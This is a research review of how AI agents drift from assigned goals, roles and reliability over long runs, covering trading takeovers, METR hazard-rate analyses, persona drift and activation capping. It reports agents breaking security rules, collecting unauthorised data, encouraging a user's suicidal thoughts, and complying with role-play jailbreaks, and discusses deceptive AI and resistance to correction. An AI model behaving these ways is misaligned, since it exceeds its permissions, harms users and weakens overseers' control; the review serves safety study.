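A model might follow a bad history because another model wrote it, or because it is long and consistent. Menon and colleagues' goal-reversal test helps to separate these explanations. A model maximised profits for 15 quarters, then the experimenters changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. It had ten quarters to change course, with its own earlier trades still in view. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, so a model's own history can also keep it pursuing an outdated goal.

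The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and sold everything, although it had followed its mandate until the experimenters changed it. Its trades matched its goal again, but it had a false belief about its past that a score based only on trades could not detect.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran takeovers with a control that Menon and colleagues lacked. They gave a model either its own history or another model's and compared how it handled the same later tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. For each habit, they measured how far the model had moved from its own usual behaviour towards the other model's. Suppose one model normally writes four-word search queries and another writes ten-word ones. If the first writes seven-word queries after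 inheriting the second's history, the shift is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5.

Models often took on habits from the history they inherited. A small model searched more carefully after inheriting a strong model's work, and a strong model checked its work less after inheriting a small model's. When Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures, the effect on performance shrank but did not disappear. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the transfer of habits. This helped strong models that had inherited weak models' work, although they still did worse than with their own history. The experiments used fairly small models and did not involve goal drift, but they make it more plausible that the drift in the trading takeovers came from the inherited text.

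A foreign history may also contain clues that make recovery easier. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested whether models could tell when text had been inserted into their earlier turns. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on the method, and it never disowned its own text. It also often returned to its original preference without identifying the insertion. Models that were only told to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. A trading model that quickly abandons GPT-4o-mini's strategy might therefore be reacting to signs that the strategy is not its own. An agent that drifts by itself leaves no such signs, so a takeover could overestimate how well a model would recover from its own drift.

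### Instruction rank and the emergency room

Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over user messages, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues tested whether models that follow it more closely also drift less. They gave each model a profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message telling it to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run and were also among the most resistant to drift. Other models did not fit this pattern. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to keep to the system prompt but drifted readily after takeovers. Both Gemini versions usually obeyed the user, yet they reliably changed course in the goal-reversal test.

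A short test of whether a model obeys its system prompt therefore cannot replace a long run, and it may measure something other than coherence. The standard Sonnet 4.5 took the user's message to mean that its goal had changed. That broke the intended ranking, but a person given two conflicting orders might also follow the more recent one. In the pressure test, nobody had told the agent to do anything different.

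Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent must place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths in the queue, complaints and bad publicity put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the number of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient stands ahead of both insured ones and the other is last, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

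Recovery was much more common when agents sorted a patient queue than when they managed a portfolio. When models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. When the takeover involved a temporary goal, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Turnover may also have helped, since patients leave the queue as doctors see them, whereas an unwanted stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Recovery times from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

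### The takeover as a recovery test

Menon and colleagues designed the takeover to find out whether drift passes from one model to another. It can also be read as a perturbation followed by a recovery test, although they do not present it that way. The inherited run pushes the agent away from its usual state, a portfolio that fits the assigned goal, and recovery time is the number of quarters until the drift score returns to zero.

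Read this way, the experiment supports the idea of disturbing agents on purpose. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B both showed zero drift for 30 quarters in the ordinary pressure test. Nobody could have told from those records which was more fragile, but the takeover exposed a difference within ten quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) recovered after the shorter temporary phase and failed after the longer one, which is some evidence of how large a shock it could tolerate. However, these results compare different models, not the same agent early and late in a run.

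The takeovers cannot show whether an agent becomes more fragile as it works, because each run receives only one shock. A newer model that takes over in quarter 31 has not itself traded for the previous 30 quarters, so its recovery is closer to that of an agent that has just started than to that of one that has been running for a long time. As with the copies of a vending agent, an experimenter could insert an identical short stretch of bad trades after 10, 30 and 60 quarters of good trading and compare the recoveries. Choi and colleagues varied the takeover point, placing it about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a series of tasks. But they averaged each habit over all the later tasks, so their measure does not show how quickly the habit faded.

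The shock also never really ended. GPT-4o-mini's bad decisions remained in the prompt, and in the pressure version new hostile messages kept arriving. This is more like a lasting change in the agent's conditions than a brief push from which it is free to recover. Researchers can control the size and duration of a disturbance more precisely by injecting faults into an agent's tools.

All the takeovers in the pressure version also started from a single GPT-4o-mini run, chosen because it had drifted, so the ten random seeds varied only what happened after the takeover. Arike and colleagues' study had a similar limitation, since all 20 runs for each model and phase length continued from the same temporary phase. Menon and colleagues report large differences even between runs that shared a history, and describe the models' resistance as brittle. With a different starting run, other models might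 have recovered.

Average scores can also hide what happens in individual runs. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and added code comments that argued against it. In one experiment, the rule was to skip a security check to save time. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The average violation rate rose over time, but this does not show that individual runs weakened gradually. Each task was scored only as a violation or not, so the same curve would appear if every run had switched abruptly at a different point. In that case, recovery would have had little time to slow down before the switch. GPT-5 mini had also been one of the steadiest models in the trading test, so its resistance there did not carry over to code.

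Agents can drift without a hostile message or a long run. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) criticises this line of research for relying on adversarial pressure, a choice between only two goals and synthetic scores. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models without an adversary, on tasks that offered both a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models had drift rates of 0.43 to 0.61, mostly because early in the run they collected more data than they were allowed to. When an agent fails this early, there are no earlier recoveries to compare with, as with the vending agent that called the FBI.

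### The safety cost of resisting drift

A drift score measures departure from instructions, whether or not the departure does harm, and an agent that keeps to an unsafe goal is still unsafe. In the emergency room, "drift" meant treating the sickest patients first, which many people would prefer. Saebo and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, where GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules that went against security or privacy far more readily than rules that protected them.

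Menon and colleagues argue that goal drift currently limits the risk of deception, because a deceptive AI system would have to pursue a hidden goal consistently over a long period. Agents more resistant to drift would lose this limitation. They might also be less corrigible, meaning more likely to resist when people try to correct them or change their goals. If so, an evaluation that rewarded fast recovery could favour agents that return to their old goal even after a legitimate correction.

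In the trading simulation, GPT-5.1 ignored stakeholder pressure and recovered after every takeover, but in the goal-reversal test it adopted a new goal when the experimenters rewrote its system prompt. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that an agent can resist pressure and still accept correction, at least when both goals come openly from the prompt. Menon and colleagues did not test an agent with a hidden goal of its own.

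## Error accumulation in tasks of many dependent steps

An agent that never drifts from its goal can still fail at a long task, because it can make a mistake at any step. Early warning would require the probability of a mistake at each step, called the hazard rate, to rise during the run.

### Constant reliability

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the task, then it completes a task of H steps with probability r^H. The table shows the results for three values of r.

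| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(r). If errors become ten times rarer, the agent can handle tasks about ten times as long, so an improvement that hardly shows on a ten-step test can matter a lot over a thousand steps.

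The hazard rate in this model is 1 − r at every step, so the agent is no more likely to fail at a late step than at an early one. But r combines how often the agent slips with how often it recovers. Suppose an agent slips on 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten of those slips, which gives a hazard rate of 0.1%. If late in the run it repairs only half of them, the hazard rate rises to 0.5%, even though it slips no more often. The share of steps that end well falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%, while the share of slips repaired falls from 90% to 50%. In this hypothetical case, measuring recovery would give the clearer warning.

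The success rate over a whole task cannot show whether an agent's hazard rate rises along the way. An agent whose hazard rate climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over a hundred steps succeeds 37% of the time, just like one with a constant rate of 1%.

### Half-lives in METR's data

The best-known data on success at different task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR ran agents on tasks that skilled people had also done, or for which the researchers had estimated the human time, and fitted a curve of success against that time. They introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length at which the fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time,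 so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for an hour.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He found that a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human fits the data about as well as METR's own curve. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

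If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR later reported about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted 0.32 lies between these ratios, so the comparison is too imprecise to show whether the hazard rate is constant.

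People fit the constant-hazard model much less well. On METR's chart, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, and the gap is even larger than he thought. The gap may mean that people are better at correcting mistakes, although he notes that averaging people of different ability could also produce it.

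### A falling hazard rate?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change over time. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the rate is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the elapsed task time doubles.

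This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate, as *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) explains. Taken literally, a declining rate would count against using fragility as an early warning, because an agent's risk of failure would fall the longer it survived. However, Hamilton's curve fits no better overall than the one METR uses, and each was the better fit for seven language models. Hamilton also warns that long tasks in the data tend to be difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty can't be separated.

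The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while k = 0.6 implies about two minutes.

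The horizons are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours. It found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A hazard rate per human minute may therefore be very different from one per step of the agent's work.

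### How mixing tasks hides the true hazard

The hazard rate in pooled data can fall even if it falls in none of the tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. On average, 2.55% of runs fail at the first step. After a hundred steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average hazard rate among the surviving runs is about 0.13%, even though the agent has not improved. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

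Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks vary enough in difficulty, a Weibull fit with k = 0.6 is compatible with any true value of k from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not narrow this range. Hamilton's fit therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, and they may become less reliable.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same task shows how much tasks differ in their chance of success. If half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, two runs of a randomly chosen task will both succeed 50% of the time. If every task is a coin toss, they will both succeed only 25% of the time. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed in 83% of METR's combinations of model and task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

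Zhao derives the hazard rate from this agreement by using the fact that two runs of one task carry twice the accumulated hazard of a single run. Suppose an agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks, and completes the same task twice in a row 50% of the time. These two runs are then compared with a single run of a longer task that the agent also completes 50% of the time. If the longer task takes two hours, the second hour adds as much hazard as the first, and the rate is constant. If it takes 80 minutes, the extra 20 minutes add as much hazard as the first hour, so the rate must be rising.

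This method showed no clear fall in the rate for any model in METR's data. Runs that METR had started at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five models with enough such runs in the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

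Even these results assume that the first hour of a three-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, and this assumption cannot be tested with METR's data. If longer tasks are harder from the outset, success will fall steeply with length even if the agent's reliability stays constant during a run, and the drop will look like a rising hazard rate.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption on a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied its current number by the next entry in the first list and added the next entry in the second. If the number was 2 and the entries were 3 and 1, the result was 7. A chain of 24 steps was identical to the first half of a chain of 48, so the shared steps should have been equally easy in both.

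The models were less likely to get the same opening steps right when the chain continued beyond them. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in 573 when the chain went on to 48. Three later experiments on fresh chains gave the same result. In one of them, the larger model gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when it had to complete 96 steps than when it could stop at 48. On Qwen3-8B, nearly all the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half.

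The experiments also recorded where each run first went wrong, which gives direct evidence about the hazard within runs. If the hazard were constant, the chance of completing a whole chain correctly would be the square of the chance of completing its first half correctly. Qwen3-8B fell short of this by roughly 50 to 63 percentage points on chains of 48 steps, and gpt-oss-20b by 13 points on chains of 96 steps. Errors therefore came faster in the second half of at least some chains.

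Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step chains as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number. The model's failure rate returned to about its level on 24-step chains, so those steps were evidently not too hard for it. It did worse on them when they followed 24 others, either because of the longer lists or because of its own long reasoning about the earlier steps.

This is fairly strong evidence that reliability can decline within a run and that a restart can restore it. The task was arithmetic from a single prompt, without tools or an environment to act on, and both models are small by 2026 standards. Zhao did not look for signs that a run was about to fail.

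### Mittal's test with shortened context

Mittal also used 10,664 runs to try to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the length of the text. In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a series of instructions, such as transfers between accounts or edits to a short string. In the natural condition, it received one instruction per turn and saw the whole history. In the compressed condition, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but saw only recent history and a summary of the current state. In the padded condition, it received all the instructions in one prompt.

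Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% in the natural condition, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. Shortening the context therefore made the decline steeper, while delivering everything at once made little difference. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

The compressed condition doesn't quite support this, because it removed the model's earlier work as well as shortening the text. The model may have performed worse because it needed that work, and the long prompt may still have been doing some harm. Zhao's longer lists added text without removing anything, and they reduced accuracy. Mittal's result is still a useful warning about harnesses that cut old history to save money.

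In the fourth task, which was closer to an agent's work, the model had to use a tool to discover each next link in a hidden chain. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, and in 87% of runs with eight. A constant hazard rate would predict 0.87² ≈ 76% for sixteen, but Mittal measured 13%. The hazard rate may rise along the chain, or longer chains may be harder from the first link, as in Zhao's experiments. Each figure in the results table also appears to come from only about fifteen runs, and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often with sixteen links (33%) than with four (7%).

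Inherited errors can lower average step accuracy during a long run even if the hazard rate is constant. If an agent has a hazard rate of 3% at every step and every step after its first error counts as wrong, its average accuracy in a 30-step run will fall from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten. Mittal regards the fall from 0.58 to 0.44 within long runs as a sign of a rising hazard rate, but inherited errors could also produce such a fall.

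The projections in the paper contain a clearer mistake. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and says that the r^H formula gives a success rate of 0.42 over eight steps and 0.24 over a hundred. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The most likely explanation is that Mittal calculated success separately for each model and task and then averaged the results, so that combinations with near-perfect reliability dominated at long horizons. If so, the projections show the same illusion as the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The projected rates imply a loss of about 10% per step over the first eight steps, but only about 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100.

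The results are also limited evidence about current agents, because Mittal tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several open models from 2024, of which DeepSeek-V3 was the strongest. An agent that can complete a week of human work must manage far more than sixteen dependent steps, so it must be much more reliable per step, or much better at repairing errors, than any model Mittal tested on the tool-using task.

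In 21% of the paper's runs, the model produced at least one turn that the harness could not parse as a valid action. This was more common at longer horizons, though part of the increase is expected because a longer run has more turns that could fail to parse. These turns could be relevant to early warning because they are easy to count without knowing the right answer, but Mittal did not test whether they come before other errors.

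### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The r^H formula assumes that steps are independent, so an earlier mistake doesn't affect the chance of a later one. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, earlier mistakes did affect that chance, an effect they call self-conditioning. They separated it from the effect of length by comparing histories of equal length with different shares of wrong answers.

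Self-conditioning cannot explain an agent's first mistake, since the prompt doesn't yet contain any. If one mistake is enough to ruin the task, self-conditioning makes no difference to the success rate. It matters when an agent can make mistakes and carry on, as most agents do. Each repaired mistake may stay in the prompt, and if it makes another mistake more likely, an agent could become more fragile while its work still looks fine. A recovery test might detect this kind of gradual weakening. Sinha and colleagues inserted uncorrected mistakes, so it is unknown whether repaired ones have the same effect.

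Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were largely immune to self-conditioning, perhaps because working out each answer from scratch makes a model less likely to imitate its earlier ones. Reasoning didn't solve every problem with long tasks, though. Zhao's Qwen3-8B also reasoned before answering, and it still did worse on the longer chains.

More checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can make it replace correct ones with wrong ones, and recommends that evaluators count both the errors repaired and the correct answers made wrong. A recovery test should also count both, because an agent that reverses every decision when challenged will reject true statements as quickly as the false ones an experimenter plants.

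### Failures that differ from run to run

Another way to study long tasks is to repeat them and see whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with the leading reasoning models of mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to make erratic mistakes that serve no goal.

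They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, and 1 if its wrong answers are scattered so that their errors cancel out on average.

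Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question. In science questions, coding tasks and tests of safety-related attitudes, errors were more incoherent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so.

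Because the measure is a ratio, it can rise when a model improves. In the coding tasks, each unit test either passes or fails. If a model passes a given test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. A model that passes each test 90% of the time scores 0.9, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5. The better model counts as more incoherent, although it makes fewer errors and its results vary less (a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.25).

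The measure also has little to do with whether an agent's actions fit its goal. If every copy of the vending agent had reported a cybercrime to the FBI at the same message, their error-incoherence would have been zero. After readers objected to the broad use of the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to clarify that they meant the make-up of errors. They also acknowledge that the method needs a known right answer, which limits its use for studying open-ended goals.

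Length is also confounded with difficulty, since models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. Errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent, though average accuracy was similar in the two groups. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that length caused the incoherence. A question may have one wrong answer that can be reached by a short argument and several that need a long one. In that case, longer attempts would produce more varied errors whichever model made them.

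When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. This makes it less likely that length itself was harmful. Reasoning may instead grow unusually long because the attempt has run into trouble. But length would have been a poor predictor of failure in these tests, because the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

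Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, which is the part of the error due to chance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. An agent can rarely do this with its actions. When it emails a supplier, for example, it can't send ten versions and average their effects.

### Variation between runs and within a run

Hägele and colleagues measured variance between repeated runs, not variation over time within a single run. Suppose twenty copies of a trading agent each choose a different strategy on the first day and keep to it. The variance between them is high, even though each copy is steady. If all twenty instead switched between the same two strategies every week, at the same time, there would be no variance between them to reveal that each was unsteady. Ecologists' warning signals mostly concern fluctuation within one system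 over time, so a high error-incoherence score is not a sign that an agent is approaching a tipping point.

One of their experiments comes closer to following a process over time. They trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Error-incoherence rose with each step, and in the smaller models it levelled off once they could no longer follow the right path. Differences between runs built up because nothing corrected them. But every run started from the beginning, so the rise combines differences carried over from early steps with any later increase in sensitivity.

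An experimenter could measure sensitivity alone by again copying an agent early and late in its run, say at steps 10 and 200, and comparing how far each set of copies spreads apart over the same number of equally hard steps. Random token sampling would act as a small perturbation, so the experimenter would not need to plant a false statement and choose its size. If the copies from step 200 spread further apart and took longer to come back together, the agent would have become less able to correct small deviations.

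## Persona drift in long conversations

A model can slip out of its role while still doing its task correctly. For example, a chatbot told to answer only in French may switch to English halfway through a conversation but keep giving correct answers. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of persona drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by letting two copies of the same model talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other was the chatbot under test, each with its own system prompt.

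After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and had the chatbot answer again. For example, a chatbot whose system prompt told it to speak French might be asked what it would do as a tourist in London, and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Other system prompts set a character, an answer format or facts to remember. The probes never became part of the conversation, so they could not pull the chatbot back into its role, whereas asking a trading agent about its goal might have that effect.

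In 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions less and less and gradually adopted the other copy's. GPT-3.5 Turbo drifted less, but its score still fell by 10%.

Li and colleagues suspected that chatbots drift because the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation goes on. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the growing text had only diluted the prompt, its share would have declined smoothly. The researchers then raised the share by replacing a share π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the model follow its instructions better,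 although large increases lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. The result fits the attention explanation but does not prove it, because extra attention to the instructions might reduce drift even if lost attention had not caused it.

### Newer models in assigned roles

Later models still drift, but not in every setting. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. The models drifted out of character, especially when users asked for recipes or travel plans instead of interviewing the character. None of the dialogues came close to filling a context window. As the models drifted, they answered more as they would without a persona and refused more harmful requests, so drift away from an assigned role can make a model safer.

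*ANIMASK* (2026), by contrast, found that six models with an explicit character description stayed in character through whole simulated stories, typically with no decline. Without the description, a model had to infer the character from the story so far, and it drifted as the transcript grew. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found a steep decline in simulated conversations, but reminders about specific behaviour slowed it by 87%.

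### Finding the Assistant axis

The helpful assistant that models fall back on is also a character, one that developers train them to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whether models drift away from this character too. They looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. One layer's activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

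The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model scored how well each answer fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that fitted to get one point per role. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself to get its default point. The Assistant axis is the direction from the average of the role points to the default point. If there were only two dimensions, and the roles averaged (1, 1) and the default was (5, 1), the axis would run along the first dimension, and a model's position on it would depend only on its first number.

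A separate analysis suggests that this direction is not just an artifact of the subtraction. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, and it was close to the Assistant axis (a similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer, where 1 means identical). Consultants and reviewers lay towards one end, and ghosts and bards towards the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models.

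Moving the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers moved its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Larger shifts often made the models sound mystical or theatrical.

### Which conversations move a model

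Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept a model near the Assistant end. Emotional confessions moved it away, as did demands that it describe its inner experience or write in a particular literary voice.

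The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a slow return to the Assistant persona would be weak evidence of low resilience, because the user might simply have been slow to change the subject.

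The analysis doesn't fully establish this, because the messages themselves change as a conversation develops. A confession in the twelfth turn may differ from one in the second, so a change in the model's reply could come from the message, the turns in between, or both. Asking an identical question at both points, as Li and colleagues did with their probes, would show whether the history itself had an effect.

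One of the case studies includes a recovery. Qwen's position dropped when the first message told it to play an information broker who helped with insider trading. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background, rose when the user asked for explanations, and eventually returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, though it had consistently given unethical advice earlier. The user's questions seem to have caused this recovery from the perturbation, so an experimenter would have to hold them constant to compare recovery times.

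### From drift to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position predicts harm by giving it a role and an unrelated question, then making a harmful request. The further its first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often it complied with that request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The kind of role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both lay about equally far from the Assistant end.

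This is an early warning in a limited sense, because a measurement in one turn predicted behaviour in the next. But the experimenters had caused the shift with a role prompt, which anyone monitoring the conversation could have read. Such a measurement would be more useful in conversations that go wrong gradually. In one of these, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Drift and harm occurred together in these cases, but they don't show how often drift of the same size is harmless.

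### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5, a position of 2 moves up to 5 and a position of 7 stays the same. The best settings applied this minimum to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

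The researchers tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks gave the model a harmful character to play, and without capping they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the trade-off may be worse on new ones.

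The minimum was stricter than the word "capping" suggests. It was the 25th percentile of positions in the collected answers, which the paper describes as about average for the default Assistant. If so, the method probably alters many ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. The default's low rank is also puzzling, because the default lies near the Assistant end of the axis and most of the collected answers are role-play.

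Jailbreaks are sudden attacks, so the evidence on gradual drift comes from the case studies. When the researchers replayed these conversations with capping, the models gave safer answers, such as suggesting that the user seek support from other people. But the user's messages were fixed in advance, so a real user might have steered the conversation elsewhere. The three models were also well behind the frontier, and none used a reasoning mode.

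### The path of hidden states

A position on the Assistant axis captures only one kind of movement. Liang, Yu and colleagues (*Geometry of Divergence*, 2026) studied the shape of a model's path through activation space, whatever its direction. They recorded one hidden state (a layer's activations) per turn, just after the model had read the latest input and before it acted.

Their first measure, curvature, is the cosine of the angle between the model's last two moves between states. It equals 1 if the model keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. The second, variance slope, is positive if the states visited so far are spreading out and negative if they are contracting.

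Liang and colleagues tested mathematics and coding problems that users revealed piece by piece, and customer service tasks in which the agent used tools. In all six combinations of task and model, failed runs reversed direction more than successful runs, with average curvature lower by 0.03 to 0.15. Failed runs also had lower variance slopes, but the difference was not statistically significant in the two combinations with airline tasks.

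Liang and colleagues state that these signals separate good runs from bad ones before the runs finish. The signals are available from the third turn, but the main comparison averages curvature over whole runs whose outcome is already known. They do not report how accurately the signals at a given turn predict the outcome. Failed runs also tended to be longer. Liang and colleagues tried to correct for this by taking one state per turn, but a longer run's average still includes more late turns.

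They came closer to prediction by using the signals to decide when an agent should reason before acting. The table gives the average success rate across two customer service tasks and two Qwen3 models, calculated from the paper's results. Both triggers also made the agent reason on its first two turns.

| When the agent reasons before acting | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| On the first two turns only | 34.9% |
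| On every turn | 35.3% |
| When variance slope is high | 38.1% |
| When curvature is low | 39.4% |

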